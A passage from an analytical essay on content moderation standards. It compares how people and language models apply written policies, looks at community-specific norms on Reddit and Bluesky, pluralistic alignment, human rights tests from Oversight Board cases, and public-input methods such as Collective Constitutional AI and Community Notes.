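OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. The model's citing a rule is therefore weak evidence that it relied on that rule. A better test is to change the rule and check whether the verdict changes.

### Longer definitions and more consistent models

Detailed definitions can make language models more consistent than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe the documents they wrote at Cisco, one for each category of harmful content. Each document has required elements, exclusions and worked examples, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

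Three people and three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) applied these documents to 392 examples from HarmBench, a benchmark for AI safety. They judged whether each example showed an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous, per 1,000 examples.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
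| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The people had about 118 split verdicts on non-violent crime, and the models had about 33. On harassment, the people had about 17 and the models about 15, so the models' advantage there is slight. The benchmark consists of requests to AI systems, not social media posts.

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the human annotators disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators had filed an example under a neighbouring category instead of checking it against the document they were given. Others had not worked through the document's criteria before flagging death threats that had no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda argue that the documents contain more detail than a person can keep in mind while labelling.

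Real policies can be even longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words in the policy its authors assembled for the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Models may also have trouble with long policies. OpenAI suggests policies of only 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, for gpt-oss-safeguard. However, the smaller version of that model was about as consistent as much larger models on most of Berlin and Swanda's categories, even when given the full documents.

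### Different readings of one policy

Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves and tested several models on them. On a random sample, adding detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the researchers' labels.

Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually made the same decision. To study the exceptions, the researchers took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had given a warning label and asked both models which of the policy's 177 rules supported their decisions. The models were more similar in how often they cited each rule when they agreed on a label (rank correlation 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58).

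Some of these disagreements were about whether a post was acceptable at all. Gemma labelled certain posts as rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled them safe, citing an exception. Others were only about the type of violation. For instance, Gemma classified a crude sexual insult to Christians as intolerance, and Qwen as rudeness.

Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each disagreement and chose which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Cohen's kappa was only 0.27 for these choices and 0.25 for their judgments of which model had better support in the policy. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases.

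Those figures come from posts on which the models had already disagreed, so they should be low. When two members of the team labelled all 4,000 posts, their kappa was 0.81. The policy settled most posts, but people who knew it well still disagreed on some, as moderators who share a rulebook often do.

### What the text leaves to judgement

Suppose a policy bans posts that demean people because of their religion. One rater might read a joke about fasting as teasing and another as contempt. The platform could define "demean" as claiming that a group is inferior, but raters would then have to decide whether the joke makes that claim. A more detailed definition would settle more cases, but not all. A fixed list of banned phrases would need less interpretation, but it would miss new insults and flag people who quote a listed phrase to complain about it.

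A word like "demeaning" also brings back the choice between the public's view and the targeted group's, because a post may seem demeaning to one and not to the other. If the policy doesn't specify whose view counts, the platform makes that choice when it selects raters or a model. The policy could instead define the term by how a reasonable member of the group would take the post, which would include part of the targeted-group standard.

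Consistent judgments can also be wrong. Three models would agree on the wrong answer if they all ignored an exception for quotations, and models trained on similar data could easily share such a mistake. People, too, can agree without following the policy closely. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two people classified sentences as subjective or objective under 12 guidelines. They reported relying less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the work went on, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.54 in the first batch of 100 sentences to 0.62 in the second.

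A second pair had to choose the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from those choices. In the second batch, alpha was 0.58 for the labels but only 0.39 for the guidelines. This is only an illustration, because each pair was a tiny sample and the task was outside moderation. But it suggests that a platform could reach consistent decisions and still give users unreliable reasons for them, which would weaken the argument from appeals.

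Someone also has to choose what the policy says. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 apply several definitions of non-violent crime to the same examples, and the labels from two definitions differed on as many as 587 examples per 1,000. For this category, the choice of definition could therefore matter more than the choice of rater. Röttger and colleagues warn that people who write guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people are not involved. The policy's writers may not work for the platform. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, offers other developers ready-made policies on teenagers' safety.

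The rules also aren't always public. Bluesky doesn't disclose the detailed rules that its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted rules from Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. Berlin and Swanda withhold their documents because people could misuse the descriptions and examples of harmful behaviour. Users may therefore be unable to read the details that make decisions consistent.

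### Amending the policy openly

Defenders of the policy standard can accept that every policy has an author and reply that the author can change it openly. If members of a group object to a rule about slurs, the platform can add an exception, announce it, and apply it to everyone. A platform could also change its decisions by hiring different raters or switching models, but users would have no new text to read or challenge.

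Disagreements can show where a policy needs amending. When models disagreed under Berlin and Swanda's documents, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a section of the document and drafted a correction for a person to review. After these revisions, three leading models still disagreed 191 times on a large set of real chatbot conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these cases and judged most to be genuinely ambiguous, with each model relying on a different provision of the same document. More than 20 involved a conflict between a rule against slurs and an exclusion for educational use. An amendment could settle that conflict by giving one provision priority.

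Other disputes were about how suspicious to be of the user. The documents specified a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted these levels differently. Another general instruction would probably not help in these cases.

A policy is easier to amend when the model takes its text as input, because the platform can test a revision on existing posts and adopt it without retraining. But frequent changes make the rules harder for users to follow, which undermines the argument from predictability. A private company also decides for itself whether to consult anyone. The reply is therefore most convincing when a platform publishes the rules it actually applies, announces changes in advance, and gives users a real chance to object. Even then, the platform needs some other standard, such as the public's judgement or human rights law, to decide what the policy should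 contain.

### The ten-rater case with an exception for self-reference

Suppose the platform in the ten-rater case has this rule: "Remove posts that use a listed slur, unless the author uses the slur only to describe themself." Under this rule, the post should stay up, even though the raters voted 6 to 4 to remove it. The raters were giving their own views, not their reading of the exception. A system that keeps the post meets its target standard, even though its decision differs from the majority vote.

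Without the exception, the same system should remove the post. The three group members who voted to keep it could then object to the rule and ask the platform to amend it.

The exception settles this post easily, but similar ones are harder:

| Post | Decision under the invented rule |
|---|---|
| The author describes themself with the slur | Keep |
| The author calls another user the slur | Remove |
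| The author uses the slur for "me and my friends" | Unclear, because "themself" may not cover the friends |
| An outsider applies the slur to themself after a clumsy mistake | Keep on a literal reading, although the author uses the word as an insult |

The platform could exclude the outsider's post by limiting the exception to members of the group. The decision would then depend on the author's identity, which the reviewer or model may not know and the author may not want to disclose. The platform could instead require that the author use the word without hostility, but raters would then have to judge the author's tone, and they might disagree about that too.

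## Separate standards for communities and users

Hostility is easier to judge in a forum where members know how the others usually talk. Among people who share an identity, a self-applied slur may be ordinary banter, but in a homework forum for schoolchildren the same words might upset readers who don't know why the writer chose them. On this view, each community, or even each user, could have its own standard, so a moderation system doesn't need a single target.

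### What local rules gain

Suppose two equally large forums get the same kind of insulting joke. In one, 80% of members would keep it, and in the other, 80% would remove it. Any single rule for both forums overrules half of their combined members. If each forum follows its own majority, only 20% are overruled.

The gain depends on how much each forum's members agree. If the majorities were 55% instead of 80%, separate rules would still overrule 45% of members, barely better than 50%.

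Forums also have different purposes. A joke that suits a comedy forum gets in the way on a forum where historians answer questions, and moderators can remove it there without thinking that jokes are wrong. Members have usually chosen to join, too, so someone who signs up to a forum known for trash talk has accepted some rudeness that a stranger on a public feed has not.

### Shared and local norms on Reddit

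Reddit consists of forums called subreddits. Volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's rules, and every subreddit must also follow site-wide policies. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied how much subreddits' norms overlap, using 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits had removed between May 2016 and March 2017.

A removal in one subreddit does not show what another would have done with the same comment. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removed and unremoved comments. Each of the 100 classifiers then predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would remove each comment in the collection. The researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions, then read samples of the comments to identify the norms behind the removals.

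| Reach of the norm | Norms found | Examples of comments that break one |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all subreddits | 8 | Racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks, criticism of moderators |
| A cluster of subreddits | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| A single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience |

Many of the local norms concern a forum's purpose. A thank-you hurts nobody, but hundreds of them make a long discussion harder to follow. Even closely related forums can differ in tone. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite Reddit comments to be more or less supportive, sarcastic or formal, and a second model to predict how many upvotes each version would get. In these predictions, very supportive comments did much better on r/askscience than on its spin-off r/shittyaskscience, where most comments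 are sarcastic.

The near-universal norms are less certain than they appear in the table. They were inferred from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted moderators would remove, and the classifiers made many mistakes. Their average F1 score, which combines missed removals and false alarms, was 71.4%. They also relied on words and short phrases, so they may have detected slurs more easily than hostility in ordinary language. This could partly explain why Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants in only one cluster of three subreddits.

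*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) measures all of Reddit against the eight common norms, but notes that some subreddits have chosen to allow vulgar or sexualised comments that violate them.

### Filters that users set

Bluesky lets users make some of these choices individually. Services called labelers attach short labels to posts, and each user chooses which labelers to subscribe to and how to handle the labelled posts, for example by hiding them. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), the platform opened this system to community-run labelers in March 2024. One of the busiest served Japanese players of the game Final Fantasy 14.

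Under such a system, the ten raters would not have to agree. Those who objected to the self-applied slur could subscribe to a labeler that flags the word, and the others could go on reading as before. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) explains that when a platform or community removes a post, it disappears for everyone there, whereas a personal filter changes only its owner's view.

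But users still depend on other people's definitions. The streaming site Twitch, for example, offers an automated filter with categories such as "discrimination and slurs". Someone who wants to block slurs used as insults but keep reclaimed ones needs a filter that can tell them apart. In interviews for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), participants described platforms' warnings as too broad and their controls as ineffective. One said that asking TikTok to show less of something tended to bring up more of it. The paper proposes letting users describe what they want to avoid as specifically as they like. A language model would then have to interpret each description, which would have the same wording problems as a platform's written policy.

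### Three kinds of pluralism

A single model can also represent several views, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do so.

An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model answers from the perspective its operator specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, since the perspective can be one user's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

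In the ten-rater case, where three of the four group members and one of the six other raters voted to keep the post, these models would produce quite different outputs:

| Kind of pluralism | Output for the self-applied slur |
|---|---|
| Overton | Both answers with their reasons, for example that the word is a slur and that the author is using it about themself |
| Steerable, set to the group the slur names | Keep, the answer of 75% of the group |
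| Steerable, set to the other raters | Remove, the answer of about 83% of them |
| Distributional, matched to all ten raters | "Remove" 60% of the time and "keep" 40% of the time |

The Overton answer could help a human moderator decide, but it isn't itself a decision. Someone must also judge which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, possibly with further restrictions for safety. If the minimum were 50%, this answer would no longer include "keep".

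Steering produces a decision, but only after someone has chosen the perspective. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined perspectives can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent. For example, the output "keep" doesn't show that a member of the group voted to remove the post.

The distributional model reproduces the disagreement most faithfully, but using its answers directly as decisions would be unfair. Given two identical posts, it would keep one and remove the other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Applying a threshold to the 60% would avoid this, but the platform would again be making a single decision for everyone.

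Getting the distribution right is also difficult. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts individual ratings by sending each text through parts of the network that specialise in different kinds of rater. On 107,620 texts rated for toxicity, it had a lower average error than rival models, including a version of jury learning, for every demographic group. On a safety dataset where demographics predicted little of the disagreement, a fine-tuned language model outperformed it. Knowing raters' age, gender and race therefore helps only when those traits are related to how people judge the material.

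### Disagreement within a culture

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) offers evidence against treating each country as having one view, though countries are an obvious place to draw the boundaries between standards. Its framework, PACT, consists of social situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as a guest in Japan wanting to keep their shoes on in a host's home.

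In the human part of the study, 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States gave 4,098 judgements on 63 situations set in various countries. They said what they would do themselves and what most people there would consider appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more common answer, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70.

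Agreement was lowest when people judged situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that people see more variety within their own group and understand unfamiliar cultures through simpler schemas. If the same is true of moderation, outsiders whom a platform asks about a country's norms could agree on an answer that its own people would dispute.

The outsiders' agreement may instead reflect politeness more than a simplified picture of the culture. The instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation. People judging a foreign country may have deferred to that expectation, while locals felt free to question it.

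The country where a situation took place was still the strongest predictor of whether people followed the norm. But a national majority can be narrow, and local rules then help little, as with the forums split 55 to 45. Responses also depend on whether people are asked what they would choose for themselves or what they think is appropriate. Brazilians chose the personal preference 42.1% of the time for themselves but thought it appropriate 30.0% of the time, while South Africans chose it 33.9% of the time and thought it appropriate 41.1% of the time. A platform that wants to follow "Brazilian norms" would have to choose between these two measures.

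Language models did not capture the disagreement well. Borah and colleagues checked whether a model's answers varied most on the situations that divided people, and the best correlation was only 0.24. Telling a model to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender brought two models closer to the human rates of choosing the preference but made others slightly worse. The situations involved everyday etiquette and had two permitted answers, so the figures may not carry over to hate speech. But they show that a model can match a country's majority without representing how divided its people are.

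### Training a model on one group's feedback

A platform could also build a separate model for each group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes to chatbots. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven existing language models further, using one group's ratings at a time.

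Models trained on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so a model trained on women's ratings learns from women who often disagree with each other.

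How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than which group they chose. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, about 53% more than the 0.158 from majority voting. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, perhaps because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little data. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Majority voting may therefore have done worse because it discards how strongly raters felt, not only because it drops the minority's ratings.

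Adding emotional awareness as a second training goal also reduced the improvement on toxicity. Models trained to reduce toxicity alone improved by 0.243 on that measure, while those trained on both goals improved by 0.159 and showed no significant gain in emotional awareness over the toxicity-only models.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every group's model by the same standard of toxicity. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but they don't measure whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings. Not every community wants lower toxicity either, and a forum that enjoys insulting banter might consider the largest reduction the worst result.

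### Where local choice runs out

A filter works for content that harms people only when they read it. It does much less about a post that reveals someone's address or urges others to attack them. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of filters for hate against disabled people, points out that other users can still see what one user has filtered out. Those users can then act on the post, so the platform has to decide whether to remove it for everyone.

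Posts also reach people outside the communities where they were written. A recommendation or a screenshot can show a small forum's joke to a stranger who doesn't know the history that made it funny. Chandrasekharan and colleagues observed that some subreddits banned posts about Donald Trump to avoid attracting his supporters from elsewhere on the site. A platform could apply the original forum's rule to the post and a stricter rule to recommendations, so that the self-applied slur stays up among the people who understand it but doesn't appear in everyone's feed. This would not stop people from sharing screenshots.

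Communities can also have unjust norms. If most members of a forum enjoy degrading immigrants, a system that correctly enforces the forum's standard will protect that abuse. The members' consent does not justify it, because the immigrants did not consent. Members may also have little say over the norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred Reddit's norms from what moderators removed, and many of these norms were not written rules. One of the most widespread was against criticising moderators, which looks more like a norm that suits moderators than one their communities chose.

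### A common minimum beneath local rules

Supporters of local standards can answer much of this by setting a common minimum that communities could make stricter but not more permissive. Reddit already has site-wide policies and has banned subreddits that broke them. Sorensen and colleagues likewise expect customisation to happen within guardrails.

Bluesky's system has a lower layer that users cannot adjust. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes labelers that the company runs for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national authorities' requirements. These labelers apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and the company does not specify in advance which labels they use.

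The hard part is deciding what belongs in the minimum. One option is to include whatever nearly all communities already forbid. Evidence from Reddit suggests that this minimum would protect moderators from criticism but leave out much hostility towards Muslims and immigrants. The worst communities could also remove a norm from the minimum if enough of them rejected it. National law has more authority, but it varies between countries, and governments can use it to silence critics. The next section examines human rights law as another candidate.

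Local rules are justified when members accept a norm and bear its effects, which suggests that the platform-wide minimum should cover serious harm to people who have not accepted it. That would include threats, published home addresses and calls for violence in any community, but not rudeness between willing members or jokes on a history forum. The platform would still have to decide what counts as serious harm, and a community's members cannot settle that alone when the harm falls on outsiders.

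This test would probably leave the self-applied slur to local rules. The author's own forum could keep the post and the homework forum could remove it, and neither decision would be a mistake. Some members of the group might object that the word harms them wherever it appears, even when another member uses it. If the platform accepted that claim, it would have to remove the post from both forums.

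## Human rights law and public deliberation

If users vote on which harms belong in the common minimum, a majority can decide that a minority's harms don't count. Two other approaches limit the majority's power. Human rights law requires a particular kind of justification for removing content, however many people want it removed. A fair procedure lets people with different values help choose the principles, in the hope that those who lose can still accept the result.

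### The test in Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds (reprinted in Australian Human Rights Commission, *Freedom of information, opinion and expression*, 2013). States may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Lawyers call these conditions the three-part test of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality.

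The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how each part works. Legality requires a public rule that is precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it and does not give its enforcers unlimited discretion. A platform that removed posts for being "inappropriate" without defining the word would probably fail this requirement.

The restriction must also serve one of the listed aims. Preventing offence is not one of them, and Article 19 covers even deeply offensive expression. Protecting morals is a listed aim, but the Committee insists that such limits cannot rest on a single tradition, so a majority cannot use this aim to ban whatever it dislikes.

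Finally, the restriction must work, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. For example, a state that bans advertising in one language to protect speakers of another fails this test if it could protect them without restricting speech. The state bears the burden of proof and must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat.

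The result of this test can differ from a majority vote in either direction. If 90% of raters would remove a post only because it disgusts them, the removal has no legitimate aim, but a removal that only 10% support could pass if the post reveals their home addresses. Some widely shared norms would also be hard to justify under the test, such as the norm against criticising moderators that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found across Reddit.

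The treaty binds states, not companies, but in 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed principles under which businesses should avoid contributing to human rights abuses, and Meta has committed to them. In 2018, the United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur* called human rights law the authoritative global standard for expression on platforms. According to Lawfare, adopting that standard would be a significant change for most companies, which don't base their rules on any single body of law.

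### A slur in a Polish election campaign

The Oversight Board applies the three-part test to Meta's decisions. One case in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) concerns a meme that the far-right Polish alliance Confederation posted on Facebook before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The meme showed a Black man walking up behind Prime Minister Donald Tusk, with text saying that the EU's migration pact had brought in the "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person that many people consider derogatory. The post had about 170,000 views. Ten users reported it, and Meta left it up.

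The Board first considered Meta's own policy, which bans slurs and defines them as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". Meta had decided in 2023 not to list this word as a slur because it considered the word historically neutral and worried that software would remove posts containing similar words. A majority of the Board disagreed, citing Polish dictionaries, guidance from the Polish Language Council, and the word's earlier use to mean "slave". The majority found especially compelling that the people the word refers to see it as harmful, and so treated the targeted group's judgement as evidence. A minority accepted that the word could be offensive but wanted clearer evidence that using it inherently excludes and intimidates people.

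Under Article 19, the Board found the rule clear enough, although Meta had enforced an updated version for months while publishing it only in US English. The Board also accepted that the policy had a legitimate aim, protecting equality and non-discrimination, but its members split over necessity.

The majority argued that repeated use of the slur makes discrimination and violence against Black people more likely. The election increased the risk, because vigilante groups were organising on social media to intimidate foreigners and the post came from a party with a large following. The party could have made its case about immigration without the slur. The majority also thought a label or warning screen would do too little about the cumulative effect of such posts.

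The minority replied that the post called only for a vote and was not likely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. They argued that if a platform can remove a post for contributing to a cumulative harm, it no longer has to show that the post itself causes any harm. They also gave more weight to voters' access to what parties say, and pointed to less intrusive measures than removal.

The Human Rights Committee's demand for a direct and immediate connection seems closer to the minority's position. The majority answered that a company should not have to meet the standard for criminal punishment. It reasoned that a court investigates after the event, whereas Meta acts in real time with incomplete information. If Meta waited until violence was imminent, it would act too late. The outcome therefore depends less on the wording of Article 19 than on how strictly it applies to a company.

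The test has also led the Oversight Board to rule against a removal. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, Meta's software had removed a comment containing "tugeges", which the company defined as an insult to Kikuyu people. Kenyans had come to use the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. The Board found that the comment was political criticism and that removing it did nothing to protect anyone's rights.

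The self-applied slur in the ten-rater case would probably stay up as well, since its author attacks nobody. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reports that Meta restored five posts that used slurs in a self-referential or positive context, including one where a Greek drag performer used a slur for gay men about themself. Under its own policy, Meta allowed some of the posts as self-reference, one as affectionate and one as raising awareness of a community's history. The Board's short decision does not apply Article 19, so it is only indirect evidence of what human rights law requires.

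### Whether a law for states can guide a platform

Two parts of the law may seem to conflict. Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Cato Institute's *International Law Hate Speech Online* notes that American courts forbid the US government from banning hate speech, and that neither rule strictly binds a private platform. Supporters of the human rights standard can accept this because they want companies to answer the same questions as governments without taking on the same legal duties. *But Facebook's Not a Country* adds a practical reason for using the standard, which is that no other source of speech rules is as widely known or as formally adopted.

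Human rights law also leaves many cases open. Oversight Board members applied the same test to the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about the Polish post. They split again in September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, over a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". They disagreed about what the statement meant, which Article 19 cannot settle. The majority read it as an accusation against refugees as a group, and a minority read it as being about the politician's supposed opinions.

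Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* replies that all international law develops through interpretation. The threshold for what counts as torture, for instance, has fallen over time. This is a good reason to expect clearer standards eventually, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a label for the Polish post today. The law can already rule out some reasons for removal, such as offence alone, even when it leaves several outcomes possible.

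A flexible standard may also suit the companies it is supposed to constrain. *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021) asks why businesses so intent on growth have been so quick to embrace human rights law. If the test can justify either keeping or removing a post, a platform can do what it already wanted and describe the result in the language of rights. Publishing the reasoning makes this harder, because outsiders can compare decisions.

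In *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, Dvoskin (2023) objects that the approach gives power to experts while appearing to give it to the people. The Board does consult outsiders, and it received 18 public comments on the Polish and German posts it decided together. But its members, a small panel who must give reasons, still make the final decision by majority vote.

Such a panel can review only a tiny share of removals, so a platform would have to turn the panel's reasoning into rules that software can apply. The results so far are uneven. In the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta's classifiers and human reviewers had left up two posts that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta told the Board that it now uses language models for a second check, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it won't catch an attack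 that the earlier systems missed.

### Principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. In his view, developers don't have to identify the true morality before aligning a system. Even if they found it, many people would reject it, and building it into widely used systems would impose one group's values on everyone else.

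Gabriel considers several ways to find principles. One is to look for those that people with different outlooks already support for their own reasons, and human rights are a leading candidate. Another is to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and consider which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation.

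Someone behind the veil of ignorance wouldn't know whether they belonged to the group a slur targets. They would have reason to want an exception for self-reference, which they might need, and to want coded insults removed even if most users missed them. This reasoning favours minorities more than an ordinary vote does, but it doesn't determine how many wrongful removals are worth accepting to catch one more insult.

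Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two popular targets for AI systems: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither justifies the system's behaviour to all of them. They propose that alignment means treating people's claims fairly, and that its target should be principles that come from a fair process.

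In moderation, the author has a claim to speak, the person attacked has a claim to take part without intimidation, and other users have a claim to read what they choose. A principle that all three could have helped to shape might address these claims, even if one of them still dislikes the decision. Telling an author that the software did what the platform intended addresses none of them. However, two reasonable procedures for shaping a principle could produce different ones, so much depends on how the procedure is designed.

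### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried one such procedure with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers asked members of the public to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a chatbot. During training, a model compares possible answers against these principles, and the chatbot learns from the comparisons.

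The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can submit their own, but cannot reply to each other. The organisers supplied a few initial statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or a few dozen each.

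Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To choose statements, the organisers used a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus score = agreement rate in group A × agreement rate in group B

With the same average agreement, a statement scores higher when its support is spread evenly across both groups. If 75% of each group agrees, the score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. If 95% of one group and 55% of the other agree, the average is still 75%, but the score falls to 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52.

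The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, then grouped the most widely supported ones and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias across nine categories, such as race, disability and age. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

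These results show that public input need not make a model less capable, but not how faithfully the model follows the public's wishes. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow particular principles in their constitutions. The experiment also produced general principles for a chatbot, and people can agree on "be impartial" much more easily than on whether to remove the Polish meme.

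Later consultations used other methods. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots in small online groups and question experts. This was closer to deliberation than voting on Polis, because participants could hear objections and change their minds. In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot answers, compared their rankings with its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of those rules. Each company decided what to do with the results.

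### Small samples and chosen questions

A random sample of a thousand people can represent a large population fairly well, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a 50% result. But a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about ten members in the sample, too few to show how its opinions are divided. Organisers can recruit more members of small groups, though they must then decide which groups to include, as they would under a targeted-group standard. A global platform would also need participants from many countries.

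The organisers' influence is harder to remove. In Anthropic's exercise, the organisers wrote the opening question, decided which submissions to exclude and turned statements into principles. Four people did that last step. Participants had some control over the agenda because they could submit statements, but they could not reject the organisers' wording. They also had no say in whether Anthropic should build the chatbot.

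*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score only partly answers this objection, because it protects a group of voters that Polis detects but not a minority scattered across both groups. Defenders can reply that a company writing its rules alone consults even fewer people. Anthropic also published the public's constitution, so outsiders could compare it with the company's own and criticise both.

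### Approval across viewpoints

The social network X uses a related idea on a much larger scale in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful:

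predicted rating = overall average + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two viewpoint factors, which the software infers from past ratings, capture approval that comes from a shared outlook. The note intercept is the approval left over, and it must reach about 0.40 for the note to appear.

Suppose that the average and the rater intercept together come to 0.3 for everyone, and that raters on two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the model fits these ratings with a note viewpoint of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0.2:

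0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0

The note stays hidden. If both sides had rated it 0.8, its viewpoint would be 0 and its intercept 0.5, so it would be shown. Adding raters from the approving side does not help a one-sided note. If they made up nine-tenths of its raters, its average rating would be 0.9, but these equations would still give it an intercept of 0.2.

The algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints. If only the approving side has rated the note, the intercept and viewpoint must add up to 0.7, and the penalties result in an intercept of about 0.12 and a viewpoint of about 0.58. The model therefore attributes most of the approval to a shared outlook until ratings from the other side provide evidence against that.

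A platform could use the same method for removals by asking raters whether a post should come down. The table applies the invented baseline of 0.3 and threshold of 0.40 to three posts, ignoring the penalties. In one version, the model's two sides are the targeted group and everyone else. In the other, the two sides are political, and the targeted group makes up 10% of each.

| Post | Group members who would remove it | Others who would remove it | Score if the sides are the group and everyone else | Score if the sides are political |
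|---|---|---|---|---|
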